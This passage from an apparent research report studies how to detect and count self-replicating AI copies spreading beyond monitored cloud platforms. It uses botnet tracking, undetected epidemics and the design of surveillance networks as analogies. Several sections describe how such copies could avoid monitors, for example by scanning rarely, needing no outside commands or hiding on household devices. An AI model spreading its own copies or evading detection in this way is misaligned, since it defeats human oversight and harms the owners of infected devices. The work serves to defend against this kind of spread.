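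Zou and colleagues could also estimate the number of infected machines. This requires knowing how many scans an infected machine sends per minute, which is the counterpart to the spillover rate. Sensors at the exits of ordinary networks can measure this number, because most of the traffic that infected machines on those networks send out passes through them.

Suppose a telescope covers 131,072 addresses, or one in 32,768. An infected machine that sends 358 scans a minute, the rate in the Code Red simulation, has about a 1.1 per cent chance of hitting the telescope each minute. Most recently infected machines have not hit it yet. If the population grows by 3 per cent a minute, the telescope will have recorded only about 27 per cent of the infected machines at any time. The trend is correct because that share stays constant, and the researchers' formula corrects the level:

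infected machines = machines seen so far + machines newly seen in the next minute / 0.0109.

If the telescope has seen 1,000 machines and records 30 new ones in the next minute, the total is about 3,750. In the simulation, the corrected figures became very noisy when the telescope had an eighth as many addresses.

The scan rate also gives an estimate of how many machines are vulnerable, which for AI copies would correspond to how many copies the niche could hold. If 358 scans a minute lead to 0.03 new infections, about one address in 12,000 is vulnerable, or some 360,000 of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses.

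These estimates assume that the worm picks addresses at random. A worm that starts with a list of vulnerable machines sends nothing to unused addresses until it has worked through the list, so Zou and colleagues assume that the telescope misses that phase completely. They simulated a worm that started with a list of 1,000 machines and then switched to random scanning, and still detected it before it had infected more than about 2 per cent. A worm that only ever contacted vulnerable machines would never appear in the telescope.

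### Sensors close to the vulnerable machines

*On the Effectiveness of Distributed Worm Monitoring* (Rajab, Monrose and Terzis, 2005) found that most attacking machines were concentrated in relatively few networks. The finding came from 1.5 billion suspicious connection attempts reported by more than 1,600 intrusion detection systems. Many earlier models had assumed that vulnerable machines were spread evenly across the internet.

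Many worms mainly scan nearby addresses, so this clustering helps them spread. Rajab and colleagues modelled a worm that aims half its scans at its own block of 65,536 addresses, a quarter at a wider neighbourhood and a quarter at the whole internet. It infected every vulnerable machine in under 200 units of time, compared with about 1,000 if the machines had been spread evenly.

The same clustering determines where sensors work best. The table shows how long sensors need to have a 99.99 per cent chance of recording a scan from a given infected machine. Where several numbers and sizes of sensors were possible, it gives the shortest time.

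| Placement of sensors | Units of time |
|---|---|
| One large block of addresses | 940 |
| Many smaller blocks, placed at random | 230 |
| Placed at random among the 5,000 most infested networks | 33 |
| Placed in the most infested networks | 9 |

The single block and the best random arrangement both cover 1/256 of all addresses, so the improvement from 940 to 230 comes entirely from splitting up the sensor. A smaller arrangement, with about half a million addresses spread over the 512 most infested networks, took 300 units of time, compared with 7,544 for the same number of addresses placed at random. Only 130 network operators ran those 512 networks.

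These gains are probably optimistic, because Rajab and colleagues used the same records to place the sensors and to test them, and in practice the records would be out of date. Placing sensors in infested networks would also have no benefit against a worm that scanned the whole internet evenly. But if a worm scans nearby machines more often than distant ones, a well-run network with few vulnerable machines is nearly the worst place for a sensor.

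### One botnet, several sizes

Even with well-placed sensors, researchers have to decide what to count. Published estimates of the Storm botnet ranged from under 40,000 machines to 50 million. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) attribute such differences to the lack of a clear definition of botnet size. They tracked 472 channels through which operators gave orders to their machines. One botnet had 48,500 members over the tracking period but no more than 3,000 online at once. Counts of user names also differed from counts of internet addresses. The largest botnet sizes were over 450,000 by one measure and about 100,000 by the other.

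Some operators ordered their machines to open extra connections under new names. In 20 botnets totaling about 130,000 members, this created nearly 2.4 million clones, or about 18 per member. Other operators temporarily moved their machines from one botnet to another, so a count taken just after a move would show growth that had not occurred. An investigator who counted AI processes instead of active systems could be misled in the same way.

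Cumulative counts are especially poor evidence of growth, because they rise even in a population of constant size as new members replace old ones.

### Mirai's noisy growth

Mirai, a botnet of household cameras, routers and video recorders, was unusually easy to track. Each infected device scanned random addresses for other devices that still had factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) identified these scans by the target's address, which Mirai put in a field that normally holds an arbitrary number.

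"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" used a network telescope of 4.7 million mostly unused IP addresses to track infected devices. Their number doubled about every 75 minutes at first and reached nearly 65,000 within 20 hours in August 2016. It later held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 and peaked at about 600,000. The devices' owners kept no useful logs, but the infected devices could be detected because their scans for new victims reached the telescope.

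### Kimwolf, behind the home router

Kimwolf grew larger than Mirai without that kind of exposure. SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* reports that it has been active since at least August 2025 and has infected over two million Android devices. About two thirds of them were television boxes, mostly from obscure brands.

Krebs on Security (2026) explains how the Kimwolf botnet spread. Residential proxy networks rent out access to home internet connections, often through apps or television boxes that relay customers' traffic without the owner's knowledge. Customers were not supposed to reach other devices in the home, but they could do so by using domain names that pointed to local addresses. Kimwolf's operators did this on IPIDEA, the largest such network, and found television boxes that accepted commands from anyone on the local network because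 the manufacturers had left a testing tool switched on.

A network telescope would have missed these attacks because they travelled through rented connections to devices behind home routers. Kimwolf also grew differently from Mirai. Devices infected by Mirai scanned for others to infect, so scanning increased as the botnet grew. Kimwolf's operators recruited devices from a rented pool, so the number of new infections depended more on the pool and the operators' effort than on how many devices were already infected. The average number of offspring per copy, a measure used for AI copies, would therefore describe Kimwolf's growth poorly.

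Even so, the botnet left traces on well-run services. The security company QiAnXin XLab received its first sample of the malware on 24 October 2025. According to the company's *Kimwolf Exposed*, the domain name of Kimwolf's control server was then the second most popular in the rankings of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and it overtook Google a week later.

Benjamin Brundage, a student who runs the security firm Synthient, worked out how the Kimwolf botnet spread by comparing the addresses of new infections with those IPIDEA offered for rent. By early December, he had found that they matched. He warned the proxy companies privately on 17 December and published his findings in January. XLab had the most direct count of infected devices but still described the route as unclear in its December report.

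About 1.36 million addresses contacted XLab's sinkhole on 3 December, and about 1.83 million did the next day. The count rose partly because someone else had disabled other control servers, and many of the devices that had used them switched to XLab's. After the operators moved to new servers, the daily count dropped to about 200,000, though Kimwolf itself had not shrunk by nine tenths. At the end of December, Synthient was still tracking roughly two million exploited addresses in a week, all from IPIDEA's pool.

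Both figures count IP addresses, not devices. Home connections change address, so one TV box can appear several times. SecurityWeek reports about 12 million addresses a week for just over two million devices. But a sinkhole misses devices that are switched off or that report to other servers. XLab therefore put the true number of devices above 1.8 million.

The two companies also disagree with others about how many botnets there were. XLab and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attribute Kimwolf and an earlier botnet, Aisuru, to the same operators, but Krebs on Security concluded that a different group ran Aisuru.

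### What the takedowns achieved

Most of the takedowns hit control servers and left the devices infected. CyberScoop and The Hacker News (2026) report that Lumen had blocked more than 550 control servers of Aisuru and Kimwolf since early October 2025. Yet Brundage said in early December that Kimwolf had almost doubled in a week.

Unknown parties disabled Kimwolf's domain names at least three times. On 12 December, its operators began publishing the address of their control server on the Ethereum blockchain, where no company can delete it. After one takedown, Brundage saw the botnet recover from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. The boxes were still open to attack, and IPIDEA still provided a way to reach them.

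IPIDEA said in late December that it had closed this route, and Brundage's tests supported the claim. In January 2026, Google disrupted IPIDEA itself, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red*. CyberScoop reports that the proxy network was back at nearly half strength within hours and later grew past its old size to about ten million addresses. Unit 42 found a new version of Kimwolf on 3 February. On 19 March, according to Krebs on Security (2026), American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the online infrastructure of four botnets, including Kimwolf, that had compromised more than three million devices in total.

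A count of blocked servers is a poor measure of how many devices remain infected, and a worse one of how many could be infected again. Closing IPIDEA's route targeted the source of new infections but did not change the software on the television boxes. If another proxy network offers the same access, attackers could use it to infect the same boxes.

### Quarantining infected customers

Internet providers can act directly on infected homes. Çetin and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this with a provider whose customers had Mirai infections. The provider quarantined some customers, which restricted their connection and showed them instructions for cleaning their devices. It emailed others and did not notify a control group.

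Within 14 days, 92 per cent of the quarantined customers were free of the infection, compared with 74 per cent of the control group. The emails had no measurable effect. Mirai runs only in memory and disappears when the device restarts, which helps explain the control group's high rate. Surprisingly, only 5 per cent of the customers who got rid of the infection were reinfected in the following five months.

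These rates allow a rough guess at how quickly AI copies disappear from household devices, which the replication experiments did not measure. If losses were steady over the two weeks, the control group lost about 25 per cent of its infections every three days, and the quarantined group about 42 per cent. If AI copies in a niche disappeared at the control group's rate but their number still grew by 20 per cent every three days, new copies would have to equal 45 per cent of the existing number in that time. At the same rate of copying, quarantine by every provider would cut growth to about 3 per cent every three days and raise the doubling time from eleven days to about two months.

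Tougher enforcement on cloud platforms has almost no such effect. But the rates borrowed from Mirai may be too high. A copy that survived restarts would last longer than Mirai, and a provider can only quarantine customers whose infections someone has noticed. Çetin and colleagues could track Mirai infections through honeypots and network telescopes because Mirai generated so much detectable traffic.

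### Hosts that tolerate abuse

Large AI models can't run on a television box, but they can run on servers rented from a provider that ignores complaints. MaxiDed was one such "bulletproof" host until Dutch police seized its servers in 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) analyses MaxiDed's databases.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers they had rented from many ordinary hosting companies, so it did not depend on its own machines. Customers chose servers whose sellers would tolerate abuse, and if one hosting company cut off a server, others could supply a replacement. Noroozian and colleagues looked for a small group of suppliers whose withdrawal would have crippled the business, but found the supply was too diverse.

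This makes it harder to separate governed platforms from the niche. Suppose one reseller's customers keep 100 AI copies running on servers from 50 hosting companies. Each company sees two copies and removes them when complaints arrive, but the reseller soon moves them to another company. All 50 companies could report a small problem and prompt removal while the reseller's population stayed at 100 or grew. The companies would have to compare customer records to see that the copies came through the same reseller.

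### How far AI copies resemble a botnet

The comparison between botnets and AI copies is strongest for the machines they can run on. The Kimwolf botnet shows that millions of household devices can stay vulnerable for months, and that taking down servers does little to protect them. It also shows that growth on such devices can leave traces on well-run services long before anyone understands where the growth comes from.

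The comparison is weaker for the software, because Kimwolf's program fits on one cheap television box, whereas the mid-sized model in Anthropic's test needed 15. The copies might also be easier to notice, because a group of boxes running one model would have to exchange data constantly, and owners might see their films stutter.

AI copies may also scan much less than worms do. A system that can reason about its targets could choose a few promising machines instead of trying millions of addresses. In the Code Red simulation, about 340 infected machines doubled the telescope's usual traffic. If each machine scanned at a hundredth of the rate, doubling the traffic would take about 34,000 machines. Honeypots might do better if they attracted copies looking for particular targets, and some researchers now build honeypots for AI agents.

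Sinkholes would detect nothing if every copy ran its own model and received no outside commands. But if the copies relied on a shared model server, as in Anthropic's test with GLM-5.2, investigators could look for a pattern they know from botnets, in which unrelated household devices all contact the same machine.

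## Outbreak records: epidemics that grew where surveillance was weak

Epidemiologists have a much longer record than botnet researchers of populations that spread where nobody was counting. In each of the four outbreaks below, health officials had low or falling counts from the places they watched while the disease continued elsewhere. The uncounted cases came to light within weeks in one outbreak and after years in another.

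### Zika in Cuba, 2017

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects. Researchers first detected it in Brazil in May 2015, and by 2016 it had reached 48 countries. Countries in the Americas report their cases to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), and by mid-2017 those reports had almost stopped. Cuba reported 187 laboratory-confirmed cases for 2016 and none for 2017 or 2018.

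*Travel surveillance and genomics uncover a hidden Zika outbreak* (Grubaugh, Saraf and colleagues, 2019) collected travellers' diagnoses from health authorities in Florida and Europe. From June 2017 to October 2018, 90 of the 91 cases in Florida and 63 of the 64 in Europe were in people who had been to Cuba. The researchers also checked whether more travel could explain the rise in cases. Passenger numbers rose 1.2- to 1.5-fold between 2016 and 2017, while cases rose 5.3- to 7.2-fold. Similarly, a cloud provider that found more AI copies arriving from a poorly monitored platform would need to check whether copies were moving between platforms more often before it concluded that they were multiplying there.

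Grubaugh and colleagues estimated the size of the outbreak by comparing infection rates among travellers with locally reported rates in 23 other countries, then applying those ratios to Cuba. They estimated 5,707 unreported cases, nearly all in 2017. The interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the possibilities, ran from 1,071 to 22,611. The ratios varied greatly from country to country. Where there were enough traveller cases to compare, the travellers' curve usually rose and fell with the local one (the average correlation was 0.77), but the rates differed by orders of magnitude. As in the two-platform example, exported cases tracked the trend well but were a poor guide to the level.

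Researchers used virus genomes to date the start of the spread. *Infected travelers reveal Cuba's hidden Zika outbreak* (2019) explains that viral mutations occur at predictable rates and so serve as a molecular clock. The more two viruses differ, the longer ago they shared an ancestor. Grubaugh and colleagues sequenced viruses from nine travellers who had arrived in Florida from Cuba and added one published Cuban genome. The viruses belonged to four groups, each from a separate introduction to the island, and each group's common ancestor dated from between July and September 2016. The outbreak peaked 11 to 13 months later.

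Cuba's outbreak came a year after those on neighbouring islands, possibly because the government had started an aggressive campaign against mosquitoes in February 2016. The researchers had no data on mosquito numbers to confirm this. If the campaign did cause the delay, the low count in 2016 reflected real control that did not last.

The travellers' cases rose in the summer of 2017, and the analysis appeared in August 2019. People in Cuba had known about the outbreak much earlier, since Reuters reported 1,847 cases there in 2017. But Cuba had not reported them to PAHO, and nobody had yet combined the travellers' diagnoses from Florida and Europe. A later outbreak was detected sooner. From September 2025, GeoSentinel, a network of travel clinics, saw more travellers return from Cuba with chikungunya, another mosquito-borne disease. PAHO reported a large outbreak there only afterwards, according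 to *Epidemiological and genomic features of chikungunya virus disease in travellers* (2026).

Infected travellers can reveal outbreaks only in the places they visit. The Florida and European records contained no cases from Angola, India, Cabo Verde, Vietnam or Thailand, although all five were known to have had Zika outbreaks.

### Ebola in Guinea and Sierra Leone, 2014

In spring 2014, Guinea seemed to be getting its first Ebola outbreak under control. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Epidemiological update* (2014) lists only six patients in isolation on 12 May. Two of the affected districts had not had a new case since early April, and two others since the end of March. The update concluded that the outbreak "seems to be slowing down", though a new patient on 7 May pointed to recent transmission.

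Others were more confident. KAZU (2015), a public radio station, reports that Guinea's health ministry had called the outbreak "nearly under control" as early as 15 April. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the CDC, flew home in May thinking "This is close to over", according to Government Executive's *CDC Officials Own Up to Missing Ebola Signals* (2014). By then, some aid organisations had withdrawn.

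Across the border in Sierra Leone, doctors tested 106 patients with similar symptoms between 16 March and 7 May, and none had Ebola. If those patients had been a random sample of everyone with such symptoms, the result would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 3 per cent of that group had Ebola. But the sample included only people who had reached a clinic and been tested.

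Ebola had already entered Sierra Leone. *Ebola in Sierra Leone* (2015), part of the World Health Organization's review of the epidemic's first year, identifies the first case as a woman who had stayed in Guinea with the family where the outbreak began. She died at home in early January, and nobody investigated or reported her death. On 10 May, two days before the date of ECDC's figures from Guinea, mourners attended the funeral of a traditional healer who had treated patients from across the border. Epidemiologists later traced 365 deaths to that funeral. Sierra Leone reported its first 16 cases later in May, more than four months after the woman's death, and the number more than doubled within days. By the end of the year, the country had recorded over 9,000 cases, more than any other.

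Health organisations had sent most of their experts to the places with known cases. By 5 May, WHO had deployed 112 experts to West Africa, of whom 87 went to Guinea, 20 to Liberia and one to Sierra Leone (WHO, 2015). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ebola's deadly escape*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that WHO and Guinea's health ministry had documented several possible cases in Sierra Leone in March. Information about two of them never reached the team investigating suspected cases there. The two countries each had part of the evidence, like cloud providers that do not share their records.

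Sources disagree about when the virus crossed the border. WHO's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015) says a few cases had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone by 23 March, while *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (2017) puts the crossing in late April or early May. Both could be partly right if some early chains of transmission died out, as small ones often do, and later arrivals started the ones that grew.

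Guinea's falling count was also less reliable than it looked. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* attributes the misleading data partly to public distrust and partly to the authorities' refusal to collect information on suspected cases. In July, a senior WHO scientist complained that the government was announcing only confirmed cases. The count therefore probably fell both because some districts had controlled the disease and because officials missed cases.

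In WHO's account of the later months, as long as one country had intense transmission, its neighbours stayed at risk, however strong their own response. A country's success could even attract cases, because patients crossed the border to use its empty treatment beds and started new chains of infection. A rising case count in such a country could reflect better care there, while the epidemic grew next door.

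### Polio in Borno, 2016

By 2015, Nigeria appeared to have eliminated wild poliovirus. Cases had fallen from 122 in 2012 to 53 in 2013 and six in 2014, the last of them in July, and WHO took the country off its list of polio-endemic countries. In August 2016, health workers reported two paralysed children in the northeastern state of Borno, and found two more in September.

*Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the closest known relative of these viruses was last seen in Borno in 2013. *Survey of poliovirus antibodies in Borno and Yobe States, North-Eastern Nigeria* (2017) links them to viruses from 2012. Surveillance had therefore missed the virus for three or four years.

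An armed insurgency had cut off about half of Borno's settlements, and no polio work took place in areas the insurgents held. Surveillance found all four cases in places health workers could reach, but two of the children came from families that had left inaccessible areas. In the terms used for AI copies, those two were imports. By then, health workers were also looking harder and could reach more of the state. Reports of sudden limb weakness, the symptom that prompts a polio test, rose from 354 in 2015 to 614 in 2016. Sewage sampling, the other surveillance method, found no wild virus between April 2016 and the end of the investigation.

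Even good surveillance would have missed most infections. *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (2018) notes that only about one in 200 infections with this type of poliovirus causes paralysis. Even if health workers would find every paralysed child and have found none, there could still be up to about 600 infections, at the 95 per cent level. Four cases suggest roughly 800 infections, or more if health workers missed any. These figures do not show that the number of unseen infections was growing. Borno is evidence that a virus can persist unseen for years, while the evidence of unseen growth comes from Cuba and Sierra Leone.

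Polio researchers use genetic distance to find such gaps. They compare a stretch of about 900 letters in the virus's genome that changes by roughly 1 per cent a year. When an isolate (a virus sample from a patient or sewage) differs from every earlier one by at least 1.5 per cent, surveillance has probably missed its ancestors for a year or more. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (2014) counted such isolates in Nigeria before the Borno discovery.

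| Year | Wild polio cases | Isolates sequenced | Isolates at least 1.5% from any earlier one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 122 | 103 | 10 | 10% |
| 2013 | 53 | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| 2014, to September | 6 | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Cases fell quickly, but the share of isolates with missing ancestors rose. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, especially in 2014, but an analyst would expect this pattern if health workers were ending the chains of transmission they could see while others continued elsewhere. More hopefully, the number of distinct genetic groups among the same genomes fell from eight to two.

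If a new virus descends directly from an old one, the time between them is the number of genetic differences divided by the yearly mutation rate. With 27 differences and nine mutations a year, the estimate is three years. Mutations occur at random, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about two years to a little over four.

More often, the two viruses descend from a common ancestor, and both branches have accumulated changes since then. The sample dates help divide the total between the branches. Suppose a virus from 2016 has 45 differences from one collected in 2013. At nine changes a year, the two branches together represent five years of evolution. The newer branch must be three years longer than the older one because its sample was collected three years later. The older branch is therefore one year long and the newer branch four, which means the newer line had circulated undetected for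 four years, a year longer than the gap between the samples.

### Wuhan in January 2020

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. By 16 January, the city had 41 confirmed cases of what became known as COVID-19, and Thailand and Japan had found three more in travellers from Wuhan. The next day, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Report 1*, used those three travellers to estimate the size of the outbreak:

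cases at the source = exported cases detected / chance that a case is exported and detected.

They estimated that chance from travel data:

chance = (daily international travellers / population the airport serves) × days before detection.

About 3,301 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people. The researchers assumed that an infected person could travel for ten days before a doctor detected the illness. The chance that an infected person would fly abroad in that time was therefore 3,301/19,000,000 × 10, or about one in 576.

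Dividing three cases by this chance gives about 1,727. Imai and colleagues used a maximum likelihood method, which gave 1,723, with a 95 per cent interval of 427 to 4,471. Even the lower end was ten times the official count of 41. If that count had been right, the chance of three or more cases turning up abroad would have been less than one in 10,000.

The estimate changed in proportion to the inputs.

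| Change to the inputs | Estimated cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,723 | 427–4,471 |
| Airport serves 11 million people | 996 | 246–2,586 |
| Eight days before detection | 2,155 | 535–5,590 |
| Two exported cases | 1,149 | 190–3,549 |
| Four exported cases | 2,298 | 712–5,341 |

The true outbreak was larger than estimated if other countries had missed infected travellers, and smaller if frequent travellers were more likely to catch the virus. The method counted only people ill enough to need hospital care, so it left out mild infections.

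Five days later, with seven exported cases, Imai and colleagues raised the estimate to 4,000 (range 1,000 to 9,700) in *Report 2* (2020). They warned against concluding that the outbreak had doubled in a week, because exported cases were still few and countries reported them after varying delays. China's confirmed cases had meanwhile risen to 440, but the researchers thought improved detection explained much of the rise. Neither the exported nor the confirmed cases could yet give a reliable growth rate, but together they left little doubt that the first official count had been far too low.

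The estimate came only 17 days after the first notice to WHO. It needed just a few cases found abroad and some airline statistics, with no data from Wuhan's hospitals.

### The same sum for AI copies

In the two-platform example, the niche holds 10,000 copies, and one in fifty starts a copy on a governed platform each generation. Suppose the provider detects half of the 200 imports. The average number of detected imports per niche copy is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, and the estimate is

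100 / 0.01 = 10,000 niche copies.

The provider could measure the detection rate with test copies, but it would have to guess the spillover rate. The table shows what happens if it guesses wrong. The intervals reflect only chance variation in the 100 detected imports.

| Assumed spillover per niche copy | Estimated niche copies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100,000 | 81,000–122,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 16,300–24,300 |
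| 0.02 (true value) | 10,000 | 8,100–12,200 |
| 0.04 | 5,000 | 4,100–6,100 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 810–1,220 |

If the assumed rate is ten times too high, the estimate is ten times too low. Detecting more imports narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't correct this error. An analyst could report 1,000 copies, plus or minus 20%, when the true number is 10,000.

The published estimates for Cuba and Wuhan show how the two kinds of error differ. Imai and colleagues had only three exported cases from Wuhan but good data on travel, and the upper end of their 95 per cent interval was about ten times the lower. Grubaugh and colleagues had about 150 traveller cases from Cuba, but they were much less certain how traveller infections related to local ones, and the upper end of their interquartile range was 21 times the lower. The uncertainty would be greater still for AI copies, because nobody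 has measured spillover, whereas Grubaugh and colleagues could calibrate their ratio on countries that reported their own cases.

Delay adds another error. The 200 imports reflect the niche's size one generation earlier, and by the time they appear it has grown to about 12,000 copies. If the provider takes another five generations to identify them, the niche will hold about 30,000. If the assumed spillover rate were off by a constant factor, the estimated trend would at least be unaffected.

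### Outbreaks that nobody found

These four outbreaks are known because someone detected them. An outbreak that sent no travellers abroad, or died out in a place without doctors, would not be on this list. The records therefore show that a disease can spread while counts in monitored places are low or falling, and that exported cases can reveal the spread, but they can't show how often this happens.

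They also leave out most of the occasions when a low count was right. In South America, both local reports and travellers' diagnoses indicated that Zika cases had stopped by September 2017. WHO notes that health workers had controlled every earlier Ebola outbreak within three weeks to three months, so Rollin's optimism in May 2014 was consistent with nearly four decades of experience. The setting was different in West Africa. Earlier outbreaks had mostly stayed in remote rural areas, while this one spread among people who regularly crossed borders.

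AI copies also lack the accumulated mutations that researchers used to date the outbreaks in Cuba and Borno. Unmodified copies of a model have identical weights, so the weights would not show how long a copy's ancestors had been running.

A clock could exist if copies passed on notes or configuration files that changed along the way. Suppose each round of copying alters an average of two lines in a file, and an imported copy's file differs from its last known ancestor's by 40 lines. About 20 generations have then passed, which is two months if each generation takes three days. In a niche where the population grows by a fifth per generation, it would increase 38-fold in that time.

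This would work only if the changes accumulated at a steady, known rate, and nobody has measured that rate. If a copy rewrote or deleted the file, an investigator might have only the model's release date. That date limits how long the line can have been running, unless an earlier copy in the line used a different model.

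## Design studies: surveillance that would detect growth outside governed platforms

A cloud provider with excellent monitoring might find nine in ten of the copies on its own machines. In the two-platform example, with 10,000 copies in the niche and 286 on governed platforms, it would detect 257. Investigators would detect as many by finding just 2.6 per cent of the niche copies. If the spillover rate halves, so that niche copies start half as many cloud copies, the provider's detections eventually drop to 129 for every 10,000 niche copies, while the investigators still detect 257.

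### Which machines to inspect

*A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2017) shows which of two linked populations inspectors should sample to discover an invading disease early. Its examples are citrus diseases that insects carry between trees. While such a disease grows exponentially, the infected share of trees stays at a fixed multiple of the infected share of insects. This multiple comes from the eigenvector of the dominant eigenvalue, as does the stable type distribution.

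In a model of citrus greening, infection is eight times as common among trees as among insects. Testing 800 trees a month therefore detects the disease as quickly as testing about 6,400 insects a month, and both take about 266 days on average. If testing a tree costs less than eight times as much as testing an insect, inspectors should test only trees, and if it costs more, only insects. When costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, splitting the budget between trees and insects never leads to earlier detection.

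Suppose the niche contains ten million devices and the governed platforms have one million accounts. One device in 1,000 then hosts a copy, compared with one account in 3,500. By this reasoning, investigators should check devices only if checking a device costs less than 3.5 times as much as checking an account. A provider already has its own logs, so account checks are probably far cheaper, and the whole budget would go to the governed platforms.

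That may be the right choice for discovering that copies exist, but it is a poor one for tracking their growth, because the calculation assumes a fixed ratio between the two populations. If copies stop entering the clouds, only the expensive checks can still find them.

A sensor is also more useful if it provides information that the others don't. Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012), in *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, redesigned the network of doctors who report influenza-like illness in Texas. They created a mock doctor for every zip code, with reporting habits taken from real participants, then built a network by repeatedly adding the doctor who most improved its prediction of hospital admissions across the state. This network predicted admissions better than networks built by favouring densely populated areas, choosing doctors at random in proportion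 to population, or maximising the number of people who lived near a doctor.

Only two of the first ten doctors were in major population centres. Influenza rises and falls together in the big Texan cities, probably because people travel between them, so reports from San Antonio also indicate flu levels in Austin and Dallas. Large clouds that receive imports from the same niche may resemble those cities. Counting copies on an eleventh cloud would then add little to the first ten counts, while a modest sample of television boxes could add a great deal.

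The method itself would be hard to transfer to AI copies because they have no equivalent to the years of past outbreak data it needs. The later approach in *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation* also needs such data. Scarpino and colleagues also warn that a network designed for seasonal influenza may work poorly for rare events. They cite a study of Beijing in which large hospitals gave the best information about seasonal influenza, but smaller provincial hospitals were more useful for monitoring H5N1 bird flu.

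### Twenty airports instead of thousands

St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, asked how many airports would have to test the waste from aircraft toilets to give early warning of a new disease. They simulated epidemics in a model that divides the world into more than 3,200 populations, linked by commuting and by flights between about 4,600 airports. Each epidemic started with 20 infected people, and each infection led to two more on average. In the main design, 20 airports tested arriving international flights, with a 16 per cent chance of detecting each infected traveller on board.

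With the best choice of sites, a network of 20 airports took only about 20 per cent longer to detect an outbreak than one covering every international airport. Doubling the number to 40 improved detection time by less than 10 per cent. Better tests also helped little. If the chance of detection halves, twice as many infected people have to travel before a test picks one up, which adds at most one doubling time when an epidemic is growing exponentially. Similarly, halving the sensitivity of every sensor in the two-platform example would delay detection by at most eleven days.

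The averages conceal large blind spots. The network detected an outbreak in Geneva after 14 days on average, but one in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, took 67 days, and outbreaks in parts of Central Africa took around 100, because few people fly abroad from such places. Wherever an outbreak began, a few dozen infected people had usually left the country when it was first detected, but the outbreak at home was much larger where detection had taken longer. A niche that rarely sends AI copies to the clouds would be a similar blind spot, and the number of copies there could be enormous by the time a provider noticed the first few dozen arrivals.

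St-Onge and colleagues could detect outbreaks in Africa sooner by choosing airports for that purpose. Their algorithm then picked more African airports, but also European hubs such as Paris, where many flights from Africa land. For AI copies, the equivalent places to monitor would be services that niche copies can hardly avoid, such as the sites from which they download models. This monitoring would still depend on traffic out of the niche, so it would miss copies that need nothing from outside.

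### How many checks are enough

Inspecting machines at random avoids this dependence. If one machine in 10,000 hosts a copy, the probability that n independent random checks all miss is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent after about 30,000 checks. If investigators recognise only half of the copies they encounter, they need about 60,000 checks to reach the same probability.

The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983, is the shortcut for this calculation. If n checks find nothing, the 95 per cent upper limit on the prevalence is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients.

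| Prevalence to detect | Copies among ten million devices | Checks at 100% sensitivity | Checks at 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

A survey of 30,000 devices could therefore find no copies even if almost 1,000 exist. The checks must also be random and independent. If each copy spreads itself over 15 television boxes, as in Anthropic's test, and inspectors can recognise any one of them, 2,000 checks would be as informative as 30,000. But checking 15 boxes in the same building might provide little more information than checking one.

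Upper limits mislead when planners treat them as estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using them out of caution can backfire in later calculations and decisions. Suppose ten regions with a million devices each all report 30,000 checks that found no copies. Each region's upper limit is 100 copies, so adding these limits gives 1,000, but pooling the 300,000 checks gives an upper limit of 100 for all ten regions together. The paper recommends being candid instead of conservative, by starting from everything already known about the likely prevalence and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

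For a continuous programme, a more useful figure is how large the population will be when inspectors first find it. Mastin's team calculates the mean prevalence at first detection as r/θ, where r is the daily growth rate of prevalence and θ is the number of randomly chosen machines inspectors check each day. In the two-platform example, r is 0.061. With 10,000 checks a day among ten million devices, an average of about 61 copies would exist at first detection, and 95 per cent of the time there would be no more than 182.

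Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019) added imperfect tests and delays to the calculation in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*. Dividing the prevalence by the test's sensitivity allows for missed cases. If an infection becomes detectable only after L days, the prevalence grows by a further factor of e to the power rL. With 50 per cent sensitivity and a ten-day delay, the average rises from 61 copies to 224 and the upper limit from 182 to 670.

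### Known trouble spots and unexplored machines

Random checks find few copies, so investigators will want to return to places where they found copies before. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this strategy can fail badly. They model a police officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood, and returns the ball to the urn, adding another of the same colour if they discover a crime.

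Suppose a visit to the first neighbourhood uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to the second 11 per cent of the time. In the long run, the officer goes only to the second. Each discovery there makes another visit more likely, while crimes in the first go unrecorded because no officer is there. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the initial balls and chance, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal.

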